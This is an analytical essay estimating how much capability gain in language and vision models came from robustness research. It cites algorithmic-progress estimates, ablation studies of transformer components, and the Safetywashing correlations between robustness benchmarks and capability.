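*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical comparison for a factor of 1.24. Using more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, that factor is worth about two and a half months of progress.

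More recent estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3x to 60x a year. Even estimates that agree may do so by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known figures of about 3x or 4x a year measure different things, some training efficiency and others the cost of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats the match between a training estimate and a running-cost estimate as a reason to combine them.

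For spillover, the composition of this progress matters more than its speed. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the historical gain by measuring its components. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its activation function or optimiser, and measured the change in compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older kind of network, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7. The effects of different methods overlap in language models too, so multiplying the gains of several robustness techniques would exaggerate their joint effect.

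Two changes, neither of which came from robustness research, grew much more valuable with scale. One was replacing LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, with transformers, and the other was balancing model size and the amount of training data better. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues credit the first with a factor of 352 and the second with 3.7. The remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes make up 88% of the total.

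Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same period is about 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in their own extrapolation, or many smaller innovations could explain it. Any spillover from robustness research would mostly have to fall within this remainder, alongside everything else that contributes to it. This limit is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the totals depend on extrapolating its curve a very long way.

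*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. They include new kinds of attention, ways of removing duplicate text, low-precision arithmetic and methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips. Judged by their inventors' aims, none began as a robustness technique.

That is fairly strong evidence about pretraining in open models, but it doesn't prove that the share is zero. If the 36 were a random sample, finding none would still be compatible with a true share of about 8%. Barnett's list is also incomplete, since it omits the checkpoint averaging at the end of Llama 3's pretraining. It excludes closed models and all of post-training, where model soups and adversarial training on text are used.

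Work from 2026 puts more weight on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements to the model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with improvements to the text, from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to heavily filtered scrapes of the whole web. The data mattered more, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. DoReMi therefore matters more to the estimate than its adoption suggests, because it is the only method in the table that chooses pretraining data.

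### Why correlations don't settle the question

Models that score well on some robustness tests also tend to be more capable, but this correlation alone doesn't show spillover. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured it most thoroughly in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, which combined its results on ordinary benchmarks using the weighted sum that best captured how the models differed. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

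| Robustness test | Kind of test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Text that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Altered versions of GLUE questions | 65.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with optimised strings of text | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Templates collected from real use | −31.4% |
| Pixel attacks on ImageNet | Worst-case changes of up to 8 levels | −41.8% |
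| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |

A correlation across models doesn't show what a robustness method does to any one of them. If a laboratory trains three ordinary classifiers of increasing size without any robustness methods, the larger ones will probably do better on both ImageNet and ImageNet-A. That would produce a strong correlation but no information about robustness methods. In a real example, Perception Encoder's large gain on ImageNet-A came mostly from general engineering.

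The attack in AdvGLUE contributes little to the benchmark's correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the original, unaltered GLUE questions had a 61.7% correlation with capability, almost the same as scores on the altered ones. The test mostly measured how well a model could answer GLUE questions.

Negative correlations don't rule out spillover either. The pixel-attack figure comes from 63 adversarially trained vision models, some of which had probably trained against stronger attacks than others. Training against stronger attacks tends to raise accuracy under attack and lower clean accuracy, which alone could produce a negative correlation. Adversarial training made DeepMind's two-token model more accurate on clean images, but the model resisted almost no attacks when it used the token for clean images. Comparing robustness scores with capability scores would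 not reveal this gain.

The correlations also change with the sample. In the conference version of the study, Ren and colleagues report 0.68 for AdvGLUE instead of 65.5%. They warn that the results depend on which models and benchmarks the researcher chooses, and that a new training method can alter them. The study is good evidence about which robustness problems larger models are likely to solve without special effort, but evidence of spillover has to come from training the same model with and without the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

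### A range for the spillover

On a strict count, there is no documented capability spillover into today's frontier language models. In vision, the only documented case is a 2019 classifier, which gained 0.7 points on ImageNet, or about 0.2 points over the best alternative available at the time.

The broad count gives a higher figure, but it depends on an assumption about weight averaging, because Meta and Google have not published how much they gained from it. If soups and related methods improved a leading language model by as much as a 2% cut in reducible loss would, their effect was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.14 to 1.24. Some of the credit belongs to optimisation research, so a reasonable range for the spillover is a factor of 1.0 to 1.25. The top of that range would be two to three percent of the total progress from 2012 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. For image classifiers,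 the broad figure is perhaps one or two points on ImageNet in the early 2020s, mostly from mixup, and close to zero for the encoders of 2025.

The true figure could be higher, mainly because developers keep methods used for capability secret. One hidden success as large as DoReMi's best result would raise the total to a factor of about two, or eight months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate. Nothing published suggests that this happened, and the failure to beat a tuned data mixture makes it less likely.

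Small experiments could also miss a gain that grows with scale, as the gain from transformers did. AdvProp helped larger networks more than smaller ones, and no laboratory has reported trying it on a model close to the size of current ones. The estimate also leaves out any use of human-written adversarial examples as training data, and indirect influence, such as that of the robustness test sets that helped Meta choose Perception Encoder's recipe.

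The largest overestimate comes from crediting robustness research with methods that someone would have found anyway. Model soups are probably one such method, because they combined ideas that researchers already had by 2020. If robustness research brought that combination forward by a year, it contributed one year's use of the method and had almost no lasting effect on capability.
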